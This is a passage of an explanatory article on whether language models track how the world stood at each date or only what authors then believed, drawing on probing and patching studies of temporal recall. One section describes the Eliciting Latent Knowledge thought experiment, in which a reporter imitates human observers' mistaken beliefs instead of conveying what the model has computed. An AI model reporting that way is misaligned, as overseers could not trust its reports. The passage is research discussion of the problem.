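# Outdated claims in training text, and how language models represent when a text was written

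## Why a text predictor needs dates, and the two things it could learn from them

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it by adjusting it to predict each next word in a very large collection of documents, mostly books and web pages. The documents come from many different years, and many of their claims are now outdated. A German newspaper from 2015 names Angela Merkel as chancellor. A physics textbook from 1880 says that light travels through an ether, an invisible medium that physicists of the time believed filled all of space. Training pushes a model to predict both documents, along with the newer ones that contradict them.

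The newspaper contains a changed fact, a statement that was true when written but became false because the world changed, in this case when Olaf Scholz took over as chancellor in December 2021. The textbook contains a superseded belief, which was never true, although nearly every physicist in 1880 would have accepted it. A reader who knows the later history can easily tell the two apart, but it is much less clear that anything in a language model's training would teach it to do so.

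A model could learn a time-indexed world model, an internal model of how things stood at each date, in which Merkel governed until 2021 and the ether never existed. Or it could learn a dated-belief model, an internal model of what authors at each date took to be true, with no separate record of how things stood. Either would predict old newspapers and textbooks well. The difference matters most for the present, because today's text presumably contains mistakes that nobody has found yet, and a dated-belief model contains nothing that could reveal them.

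### How a model learns from text, and how researchers look inside it

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls this core idea "astonishingly simple". A chatbot produces an answer by repeating this step, adding each new token to the text before predicting the next one.

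Log loss measures how good the predictions are. If a model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, it pays a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits. A word at probability 1 costs nothing, a word at one half costs 1 bit, a word at one quarter costs 2. A word at probability zero costs infinitely much, which is why training teaches a model to hedge between answers that both turn up in its text. For a question with two possible answers, one of which comes up with probability *p*, the best possible guesser pays on average

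H₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, a quantity that information theorists call the binary entropy. Lowering log loss is also the same thing as shortening the code one would need to store the text, as Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, points out, adding that "models compress text, not reality". A low loss proves that a model has found regularities in what people wrote. It leaves open whether those are also regularities of the world.

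The training cutoff is the date of the latest text a model learned from, and it indicates little about when the rest was written. A model with a 2026 cutoff also learned from text written over many earlier years, and for many questions the older answer may be the more common one in its training data.

To see what a model has learned, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They can fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, to these numbers to recover a property of the text, such as its date. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about that property. The model may not rely on that information, though, so researchers also use activation patching, in which they copy some activations from a run on one text into a run on another and check whether the output changes. If copying activations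 from a 2015 text into a run on a 2023 text changes the predicted name of the German chancellor from Scholz to Merkel, those activations help determine the answer.

### What a date is worth

In a set of 100 documents that each name the holder of some office, 70 might name A and the 30 later ones A's successor, B. A model that cannot tell the documents apart by date does best if it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Its loss is then 0.51 bits on each document that names A and 1.74 bits on each that names B, for an average of H₂(0.7), or 0.88 bits per document. A model that has each document's date and a record of when the office changed hands has a loss of zero.

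Knowing the date reduces the loss by less than a bit per document, but it does the same for every office, price, record and population figure in the collection. Few documents come with a date prefix (a date placed in front of the text), so the model usually has to infer the date from the rest of the document. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the time of collection as a hidden variable that a language model must estimate. Spelling and the names of products or other politicians give some evidence about it. Even partial evidence reduces the loss. For example, if a clue raises the probability that a document comes from A's time to 95%, the expected loss on the name falls from 0.88 bits to 0.29.

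When a question has no date, the best guess is still A, at 70%, even though A has left office. Giving this answer is not an error by the standard of log loss, because the model has correctly estimated which name tends to follow such words in its training text.

The arithmetic is the same if the documents are about the ether instead of the office. If 70 of the 100 documents affirm that the ether exists, the 30 later ones deny it, and the date settles which, the log loss is still 0.88 bits without the date and zero with it. Keeping track of when people wrote what reduces the loss equally whether a fact changed or a belief was superseded. So even strong evidence that a model tracks dates is not by itself evidence that it tracks the state of the world.

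### The two hypotheses

Let *w*(*t*) be the state of the world at date *t*, and *b*(*t*) what people believed at that date. Since people disagree, *b*(*t*) stands for the whole spread of opinion, with each set of beliefs weighted by how many authors held it. Authors write from what they believe, so a text *x* from date *t* is a draw from *b*(*t*). The world influences the text only by way of the beliefs:

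*w*(*t*) → *b*(*t*) → *x*

In practice, beliefs also depend on earlier beliefs and earlier states of the world, but only the last arrow matters here.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes text as the product of a population of agents with various beliefs and desires. Each agent forms an intention to communicate something and produces an utterance from it. The language model receives only the utterances, without labels showing which agent produced each one. Adding dates to this scheme means letting the population of agents change from year to year.

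Under the dated-belief hypothesis, the model infers a date from the context *c* and predicts from an estimate of what authors then believed:

P(*x* | *c*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *c*) · P(*x* | *b*(*t*))

Under the world-model hypothesis, the model also holds an estimate of *w*(*t*), and derives the beliefs from it:

P(*x* | *c*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *c*) · Σ_b P(*b* | *w*(*t*), *t*) · P(*x* | *b*)

The inner sum runs over the beliefs an author could have held, given the state of the world at the time. Both formulas can give exactly the same probabilities for every text in the collection. The difference is whether the model computes a quantity that follows *w*(*t*) when *w*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) diverge.

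When a fact changes, what is true and what people believe hardly ever differ, except in the hours or days before the news spreads. The two differ for decades in the case of beliefs that are later superseded.

| Statement | Date | In the world, *w*(*t*) | Among authors, *b*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel is chancellor of Germany | 2015 | true | accepted |
| Merkel is chancellor of Germany | 2023 | false | rejected |
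| Light travels through an ether | 1880 | false | accepted |
| Light travels through an ether | 1980 | false | rejected |

An experiment on office-holders can therefore show that a model keeps old and new answers apart by date, which is interesting, but it gives us almost no help in choosing between the hypotheses. Evidence for that would have to come from the third row of the table.

In a toy experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author who differ only in what they believe. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network of an older design to predict them, without telling it who wrote each one. A linear probe on the network's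 activations recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This intervention resembles activation patching, and the result indicates that the network used the information about author type.

If we read the A-type as "author of 1880" and the B-type as "author of 1980", the experiment becomes a small working example of a dated-belief model. Andreas argues that when a model is trained on authors who contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition; beliefs exist only for the authors it models in context. That may well be right for his encyclopedia, but the procedure that generated the articles did not depend on which propositions were true, so there was no *w* for the network to find. The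 experiment shows that prediction can produce a model of beliefs, but not what happens when real events shape those beliefs.

### The case for a world model

One event usually causes many beliefs, so representing the event is an efficient way to predict the texts that express them. Suppose a bridge collapse has a prior probability of 0.5. If it happened, 90% of the relevant texts report it; if it did not, 5% still report it through rumour or error. A model with no information about the collapse assigns a report a probability of 0.475 and needs about 1.00 bits per text to encode whether the collapse is reported. A model with that information needs H₂(0.9) = 0.47 bits if the bridge fell and H₂(0.05) = 0.29 bits if it stood, or 0.38 bits on average. Representing this one hidden fact therefore saves an average of 0.62 bits on each text about the bridge.

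The model has to infer the hidden fact from other texts, which is easy. A single report of the collapse raises its probability to about 95%, and a single text without one lowers it to about 10%. The average loss on the next text is then 0.58 bits, so the first document provides most of the possible reduction. Each further document brings the loss closer to 0.38 bits. The collapse also affects texts other than news reports, such as traffic notices, lawsuits and an engineering textbook written ten years later. A model could store the wording of each of these separately, but a single variable for whether the bridge fell would help predict all of them.

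Hubinger and colleagues build a general view of language models on this idea. They compare the training text to the output of a camera, where the camera is the whole process by which events become web pages that developers then collect and filter. To predict that output well, a model needs some account of the world the camera records. They also consider the rival view that a model simulates only the author of the text at hand, and they find it implausible, at least for larger models, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They do not expect a perfect simulation, though. Each extra detail about the world improves prediction less, so they expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant things much more coarsely.

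This is a good argument against a model that contains only authors, but a weaker one against a dated-belief model, which can also contain much of their environment as people at the time described it. A physicist in 1880 reacted to colleagues, instruments and published results, all of which appear in the texts.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that prediction also rewards a feature for truth as such, because false statements cluster. In a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A falsehood early in a document therefore makes later ones more likely. They then built a tiny artificial language in which each example contains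 two statements. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise random words replace the correct answers in both. A model that can tell from the first statement which kind of example it is reading reduces its average prediction loss on the second by H₂(ρ) bits, in the limit of very many possible answers. This reduction is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, their small models first memorised the individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, developed activations that a linear classifier could split into true and false.

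However, Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer as the one that is frequent in the training data for that subject. By this definition, the claim that the ether exists would count as true in any collection that consisted mainly of nineteenth-century physics. Their false answers are also random, so they agree with nothing else in the data, unlike the errors of a scientific community.

### The reply: the world saves nothing that beliefs do not

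In the bridge example, information about the event improved prediction because the reports depended on it. Suppose instead that 90% of authors would report the collapse whether or not it happened. The lowest expected log loss is then 0.47 bits per text, and information about whether the bridge collapsed doesn't reduce it. If every author is wrong in the same way, as with the ether, the text is fully predictable and the truth can't improve the prediction. In the notation above, the conditional mutual information between *x* and *w*(*t*) given *b*(*t*) is zero. Training by log loss alone then provides no direct incentive to compute *w*(*t*), and when a model's size is limited, it provides some incentive to use the capacity for other things.

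The second part of the reply applies even where authors are mostly right. We can relabel the hidden variable in the original bridge example from "the bridge fell" to "most authors will write that the bridge fell" without changing the probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 or the saving of 0.62 bits. "What later authors will write" is therefore as useful to a predictor as "what happened". The two labels differ only over events that people never get right, and by definition there is no text about those events that the correct label would predict better.

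Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion through philosophy. They argue that the standard for belief is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. The internal states of a model that has learned only from text have a different standard, which is how much they help to predict the text. Such a model may contain a representation of the world, they allow, and an accurate one will often help. But if a simpler, inaccurate representation fits the text more efficiently, it meets the standard better. They limit this claim to purely pre-trained models. Most chatbots are trained further on people's ratings of their answers, and if the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the standard. That qualification seems right as far as it goes, though the raters will reward whatever people take to be true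 at the time of rating.

Krestnikov tested something close to the reply. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how the models split probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its text would give the correct solution 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gave the correct one 59.0% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes up to 86 million parameters gave the correct one between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they did not prefer the truth to a coherent mistake. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to a difference in answer length.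 The results were similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced every name with a fixed substitute, so that France was always Japan and Paris always Tokyo.

He also varied the share of solutions that followed the false rule. At 60%, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These cases are the relevant ones for old text, because a superseded belief was usually the majority view of its time.

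These results call for caution because they come from a single author working with models of at most about 3 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. He has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version, including the claim that the experiments had shown data compression to be the mechanism. One false rule, constructed differently from the others, did lose ground to the truth, for reasons he could not identify. The main contrast is still relevant to outdated claims. Random mistakes can be detected because they are hard to predict, whereas the ether was a coherent theory with its own equations and textbooks.

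The reply assumes that the text would have been the same whatever the truth was, so it does not prove that world models cannot arise. That assumption rarely holds for real superseded beliefs. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether and found next to nothing, and their paper went into the same literature as the textbooks that affirmed the ether. A model that had to predict correct measurements as well as the wrong theories published beside them might do better with some internal quantity that fits the measurements. How often old text contains enough of this kind of evidence, and whether training ever makes use of it, are empirical questions. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes the general difficulty: language gives only partial access to the state of the world, and several underlying states may correspond to similar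 wording.

### How the alignment literature puts the choice

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also ran into this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond and a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the forecast looks fine, even though the predictor's internal computation must contain a variable for the swap. To access that variable, the researchers add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter. They train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases easy enough for people to supply the answers.

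Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms, so its answer is what a person *should* believe. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video *would* believe and gives that answer. As long as the people who supply the training answers make no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss, so the data doesn't favour either. Once those people make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

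Old text closely parallels this case. Writers in 1880 supplied the "answers" for 1880 and were wrong about the ether, so a system that reproduces their view scores better than one that corrects it. But Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor has the knowledge and ask whether a reporter will pass it on, whereas with dated text it is uncertain whether the predictor has *w*(*t*) at all. A plain language model also has no separate reporter. It only forecasts what an author would write, and under either hypothesis a good forecast for 1880 affirms the ether. Fluent ether physics from a model given an 1880 date therefore doesn't help us determine which hypothesis is correct.

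Prompting does not get around this. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a prompt conditions the model on the observation that a certain piece of text exists, and cannot condition it on a fact. If a question begins "In reality, and leaving aside what people thought in 1880", the model still predicts what tends to follow text of that sort. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay written under Hubinger's guidance, leaves open whether next-token prediction, at the limit of training, leads to a model of the world, or whether the distribution behind text differs from the world in some fundamental way. The essay's guess is that the difference will probably not matter much for uses such as alignment research, but that doesn't help much here, because the cases of interest are exactly the ones in which text and world disagree.

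If outputs cannot settle the matter, activations might. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find what a model holds true without human labels, which could pass on human errors. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that, like truth, has opposite values for a statement and its negation. Many other properties also reverse under negation, including whether writers at a given date would accept the statement. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and found in experiments that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods of this kind will also have trouble telling a model's own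 knowledge from that of a character it simulates, such as an anonymous physicist of 1880.

### Observations that could separate the hypotheses

Retrospective text is the most plentiful source of evidence. A model that has learned from historians' books about what people got wrong in 1880 has both the old claims and the later verdicts. Researchers can test whether the model represents the later verdict while it processes the old claim. For example, scientists announced Piltdown Man as a fossil human ancestor in 1912 and exposed it as a forgery in 1953. Given an article from 1930, any competent model should predict that the author treats the skull as genuine. If the world-model hypothesis is right, the model's activations should also encode that the skull was fake, and patching out that information should change what the model predicts about the skull in other contexts. If the activations encode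 only the 1930 view, that would be evidence for dated beliefs.

A positive result would be weaker evidence than it looks. People also believed the 1953 verdict, so a dated-belief model could store it under the later date and apply it to earlier dates. Christiano and colleagues met the same problem when they considered taking the training answers from the person who staged the theft instead of from the people watching. That person can label the trick correctly, which defeats a reporter that imitates the watchers but not one that imitates a better-informed human, such as a later historian.

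Testing with errors that nobody had yet corrected avoids this problem. It requires a vintage language model, one trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, so that it has no later verdicts to copy. Researchers would collect statements that practically everyone accepted at that date, some of which later proved true and some false, and match them for how often and how confidently authors asserted them. On the dated-belief hypothesis, the model's activations should not distinguish the two groups. If they separated the groups better than chance, something other than *b*(*t*) would have to be responsible. A truth probe, a linear probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones, will learn the opinions of the period if its training labels come from the period. Finding no separation would be ambiguous, because for many old errors the text of the time may not have contained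 the evidence against them. The best test cases are errors like the ether after 1887, when the contrary measurements were already in print.

Events whose outcomes were unknown at the time allow a test that does not depend on probes. Before an election or a trial, published opinion about how it will turn out often differs from how it does turn out. Researchers can give a model the text up to a certain day and compare its probabilities with the forecasts that people published on that day, scoring both by log loss. A model with nothing beyond *b*(*t*) should do about as well as the opinion of the time. Suppose contemporaries gave even odds on a set of events, when each had a 70% chance of going one way. A model that gave the right 70% would gain only 0.12 bits per event on average, and it would take around ninety independent events for that gain to be two standard errors above zero. Hindsight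 leakage, the use of later knowledge by a model that is supposed to reason as of an earlier date, could produce a gain of this size on its own, so the model's training text has to stop before the outcomes. The model also has to be compared with the pooled opinion of the time, because an average over many forecasters tends to beat most of the individuals in it, and a model that had learned only what everyone thought could beat them in the same way.

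## Telling the model the date: timestamped training and questions that name a year

The most direct way to make a language model keep track of dates is to write the date on every training document, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* with T5, a Google model that fills in words missing from a text rather than continuing it.

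### Adding a date prefix

TempLAMA is a test set of 50,310 queries for the years 2010 to 2020. It covers nine relations in which the answer often changes, such as a player's team, a person's employer and the head of a government. The facts come from the November 2020 edition of Wikidata, a public database. Each relation has a sentence with a gap, and there is a separate query for every year in which a fact held. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

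Two models learned to fill in missing names and dates in sentences from news articles of 2010 to 2018. They were identical except that one received each sentence with a date prefix, such as "year: 2014", and the other received no prefix. Both also saw a small number of TempLAMA queries to learn the format, none of them about the people and organisations in the test.

The undated model could not tell the years apart, and it frequently gave whichever name was most prominent over the whole period. It named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years before she took office, while the dated model named David Cameron. When asked for May's position in 2014, it answered prime minister, while the dated model correctly answered home secretary. Dhingra and colleagues call this effect averaging, and it matches the earlier example of 100 documents about A and B. It reduced accuracy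 most on facts that held for less than five years.

| Test | Undated model | Dated model |
|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA, 2010–2018 (F1) | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| TempLAMA, 2019–2020 (F1) | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| News, 2010–2018 (F1) | 30.6 | 32.1 |
| News, 2019–2020 (F1) | 27.8 | 29.5 |
| News, 2010–2018 (perplexity) | 11.68 | 11.33 |
| News, 2019–2020 (perplexity) | 14.37 | 13.58 |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss per token, so a lower value is better.

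The date helped on every measure, but only slightly. It saved about 0.04 bits per missing token in 2010–2018 and about 0.08 in the two later years, compared with 0.88 in the toy example, where everything depended on the date. In real news, the rest of the sentence often reveals the period, and many of the missing names have little to do with it. F1 scores of around 30 also suggest that neither model had learned most of the facts, and a date can't help with facts a model hasn't learned. Larger models benefited more. Over all eleven years, the prefix raised the TempLAMA score from 28.4 to 30.5 in the version with 11 billion parameters, but the score fell from 20.7 to 20.5 in the version with 110 million.

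Another remedy for averaging is to train separate models for different years, which Dhingra and colleagues also tried. *TiMoE* (2025) developed this approach into a set of small models joined by a router that selects among them by date.

None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it carried forward answers that were still correct. When asked for the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, for example, it gave Jerome Powell, who took over in 2018, while the undated model gave his predecessor, Janet Yellen. Dhingra and colleagues then measured the dated model's confidence in answers that were correct in 2018 as they raised the year in the query step by step to 2029. Its confidence fell faster for facts with several answers during the 2010s than for facts with only one. The model had apparently learned that some kinds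 of fact change more often than others.

The prefix also made the model easier to update. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on a mixture of old articles and new ones from 2019, the undated model learned the new facts but lost accuracy on the old ones. The dated model lost very little, and after 10,000 more steps on an even mixture it performed as well as a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. This is plausibly because "year: 2019" and "year: 2014" are different inputs, so the model can learn a new answer for 2019 without replacing its answer for 2014.

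The prefix, however, records an article's publication date, and the article may describe events from decades earlier or plans for the following year. Only about 3.9% of the sentences in the news collection mention a year between 2010 and 2018, and the prefix supplies a rough date for the rest. In the notation used earlier, the prefix labels *b*(*t*), the beliefs of people writing at date *t*. TempLAMA grades the answers against Wikidata's record of *w*(*t*), and *b*(*t*) and *w*(*t*) agree closely enough for this to work.

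### When a model has a reason to use the date

A model might not rely on the dates in its training text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated records of 25,000 invented people for the years 2000 to 2024. Each record began with a phrase such as "In 2010," and gave details such as the person's birthday, university and employer. They trained some small models on the records in shuffled order and others with each person's records in chronological order. The models trained on shuffled records answered questions about any year well. Those trained in chronological order were accurate about the years they had just trained on but poor on the others, even though they had seen the same dates.

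Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with a formula for what the year is worth. Let *I* be the question (this person's employer, say), *V* the answer and *Y* the year. The most that the year can reduce the log loss is

MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*) = H(*V* | *I*) − H(*V* | *I*, *Y*)

where the first term on the right is the average number of bits that the answer costs without the year, and the second is the cost with it. For the 100 documents about A and B, this is the familiar 0.88 bits. But if those documents arrive in order, the model first goes through a long stretch in which everyone names A and then another in which everyone names B. Within each stretch the year saves nothing. Zhao and Zhu found values close to zero for their chronological training, and the year contributed little to those models' predictions. Dhingra and colleagues had shuffled their articles, which put conflicting answers close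 together.

The experiment helps explain when a model learns to use a year. But its invented records are never wrong, so the experiment has no *b*(*t*) distinct from *w*(*t*).

### Predicting the text and its date together

A prefix lets a model go from a date to the text. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained TLM-1 to go from the text to a date as well. They started from a model with about 400 million parameters that, like T5, fills in missing words. Their training text was about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, including fiction, newspapers, academic writing and film subtitles. They added 30 tokens to the vocabulary, one for each year, and put the matching token before each text.

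During training they hid the year token 90% of the time, and the model had to work it out from the text. They also hid about a fifth of the text itself, in short runs of up to four tokens. The quantity that training minimised was

*L* = 0.5 · *L*(date) + *L*(text)

where each term is the log loss on the hidden tokens of that kind. The finished model picked the exact year 70% of the time, against 3% for a blind guess among thirty, and filled in missing words correctly 54% of the time.

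Its use of the date was lopsided. Given a year token and the sentence "President ___ made a speech today", TLM-1 filled the gap with Obama for every year from 1990 on. Duderstadt and Helm suspect an imbalance in the training text or the influence of the original model, which had learned from modern text without dates. They got around the problem with Bayes' rule. For a word *F*, the rest of the sentence *C* and a year *T*,

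P(*F* | *C*, *T*) = P(*T* | *F*, *C*) / P(*T* | *C*) · P(*F* | *C*)

The last factor is the model's preference for the word when it has no date, and a strong preference can outweigh the other factors. Suppose this preference is 0.90 for Obama and 0.05 for Clinton, and the model gives the year 1996 a probability of 0.10 when the sentence names Clinton and 0.01 when it names Obama. Obama still scores higher, at 0.009 to 0.005. If both names started out equal, Clinton's score would be ten times Obama's. Duderstadt and Helm therefore replaced the last factor with equal probabilities for the four most likely words, and the result followed each president's term of office. The model could date a sentence about President Clinton correctly, even though it did not use the date when it had to supply the name.

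Duderstadt and Helm then looked at the 30 year tokens. A model represents every token as a list of numbers, and they had given all the year tokens the same list at the start. The training objective treated dating a text as a choice among 30 unordered options, so it didn't mark 1994 as closer to 1995 than to 2015. After training, the tokens lay along a curve in order of time. When Duderstadt and Helm flattened the curve onto a line, the order of the tokens matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between two rankings) of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

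So the model had recovered the order of the years from the text. This tells us something about the time variable *t*, but very little about what the model associates with each *t*. Texts from neighbouring years share topics, names and phrases, and a model that places similar years near each other will produce such a curve even if it represents no facts about the world. Training only on novels would probably produce one too.

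Duderstadt and Helm are fairly careful to describe TLM-1 as a model of language in a particular collection, but some of their interpretations go further. As the year advances, "young" becomes a less likely word in the sentence "The United States is a ___ country", which they take to reflect an ageing population. But people who call the United States a young country usually mean that it has a short history, so they may write this more or less often without any change in the average age. A safer example is "I am generally ___ about the future", where words such as "happy" become less likely relative to words such as "concerned". This shift is evidence of what people wrote, and perhaps of what they felt, but not of whether the future had become worse.

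### A year in the question

Most language models are trained without year tokens or systematic date prefixes, but they learn from many sentences that mention years, and users put years in their questions. The year in a question sometimes has no effect on the answer. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 7 billion parameters that correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but also named him for 1970, 1995 and 2010. In a larger test, they deleted the year from questions drawn from newspaper archives, and the six models tested lost between 40% and 49% of the answers they had got right. More than half of the correct answers therefore did not depend on the year, either because the rest of the question was specific enough or because the most common answer happened to be right.

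Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, measured the effect more finely with a dataset called TimeStress. It contains 2,003 well-known facts that each held for more than three years, with their start and end dates. The test keeps the answer fixed and varies the date in the question. A model passes a comparison if it gives "Barack Obama" a higher probability after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. A model that ignored dates would pass about half the comparisons.

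Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024, with between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five best won between 72% and 83% of their comparisons, and even the smallest did better than chance. Averaged over all the models, the probability of the answer was highest for dates when the fact was true and fell gradually on either side. It was also much higher for years in which a fact began or ended than for wrong years. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that writers mention those years with the fact more often than other years, because that is when an election or a transfer makes the news. If so, the models' probabilities partly reflect how often a year and a fact occur together in text, rather than only how much of the year the fact was true.

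The models were much less reliable on single facts. The most consistent one, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, got every comparison right for only 6% of facts. This is a strict standard because each fact involves many comparisons. A fact has on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, spread over three levels of precision (year, month and day), which makes roughly 270 comparisons if every correct date is compared with every incorrect one of the same precision. A model with a 99% chance of getting each of 270 independent comparisons right would get them all right for only about 7% of facts.

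The models made mistakes well outside a fact's period of validity, as well as near its edges, where a human might also hesitate. Even for facts on which a model chose the correct date in at least 95% of comparisons, 28% of the wrong dates it preferred were at least one full length of the period away from its midpoint. For Obama's eight years in office, that would mean early 2005 or before, or early 2021 or later. Accuracy at one level of precision, such as the year, also did not reliably carry over to another, such as the month. Among the five most consistent models, a perfect score at one level came with an imperfect score at another in 38% of cases. If a model stored and used each fact's start and end dates, getting every year right should mean getting every month right too. The models seem instead to rely on many loose associations between dates and answers. Accuracy rose with model size,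 and these models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

### Where the year enters the computation

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched three models for the parts that make an answer depend on the year. They concentrated on attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has several hundred to a thousand of them. For each question, Park and colleagues removed connections in the network and identified those whose removal made the right answer less likely. They tested facts that change with the year, such as the president of South Korea in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and facts that do not, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. A few heads, which they call temporal heads, turned up for nearly all the year-dependent facts and for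 none of the others. They found two in Meta's Llama 2 and one each in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

They then switched these heads off by setting their output to zero. The average probability of the correct answer to year-dependent questions fell from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen 1.5 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3-mini. When the models got these questions wrong, they often gave an answer that was right for another year. For facts that do not change, no model's score moved by more than 0.8 points, and scores on general quiz questions fell about as little. In Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, however, the loss on year-dependent questions was less than 15% of the original score, so these heads are clearly not the only place where the year has an effect.

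The same heads responded, though more weakly, when a prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they react to more than the digits. Park and colleagues could also shift an answer towards the right year by adding a head's output from one run to another. This changed one answer about the Russian presidency from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. One of the two temporal heads in Llama 2 was more effective for such edits than any other head in the model.

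Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters use the year in TempLAMA questions such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only cases in which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two of the years asked about. By blocking parts of the network from reading the year, they found that the year influences the answer by two routes. In the first, the year changes how the early and middle layers represent the name "Cristiano Ronaldo". In the second, information about the year passes directly to the last token before the answer, and upper layers convert it into a preference for one team.

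Activation patching confirmed the first route. When Niwa and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the subject's name from a run with one year into a run with another, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely, while the answers for other years hardly changed. To test whether the year adds the same "2010" signal to every name, they also estimated a shift from other subjects, but it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the change is mostly specific to the person, as if the model retrieved information about Ronaldo as of 2010.

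The effects of the two routes roughly add up, and together they account for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect. The first route, through the name, carried 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. Niwa and colleagues tested a single phrasing in English, with the year always before the name. The first route requires that order because these models process text from left to right, so a year that comes after the name cannot affect how the model represents the name.

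### Why year-specific recall fits both hypotheses

The altered representation of Ronaldo could be a small piece of a time-indexed world model, since it behaves like a record of where he played in a given year, is specific to him, and causes the answer. It could equally be a record of what people wrote about his team in connection with that year. People writing about him in 2010 correctly said that he played for Real Madrid, so both records would give the same answer. TempLAMA, TimeStress and the year-dependent questions of Park and colleagues all come from Wikidata and test changed facts, such as teams, offices and employers. For these facts, *b*(*t*) and *w*(*t*) hardly ever differ, so the results fit both hypotheses.

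A year in a text can also be either the date of writing or the date being described, though these experiments don't need to distinguish the two. The prefix "year: 1880" gives the date of writing, while a sentence that begins "In 1880," gives the date being described, often by a much later author. Both lead to the same name when the question is who held an office, but to opposite answers when the question is whether the ether exists. Physicists writing in 1880 said it did, and later authors writing about 1880 generally treat that belief as a mistake. A dated-belief model could give both answers, as with the two verdicts on Piltdown Man.

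## Reading dates off a model's activations: people, works and headlines

The experiments in the previous section supplied a year, either as a prefix or in a question. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) instead gave a model only a name, such as "Cleopatra", or a headline, and checked whether a linear probe could recover the date from the model's activations. Much of the later work on how models represent time extends or disputes this experiment.

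### From a name to a year

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three collections of dated items. The first contains 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with their years of death. The second contains 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with their release dates. Each title follows its creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". The third contains 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, with their publication dates. One is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", which most readers could date to the pandemic.

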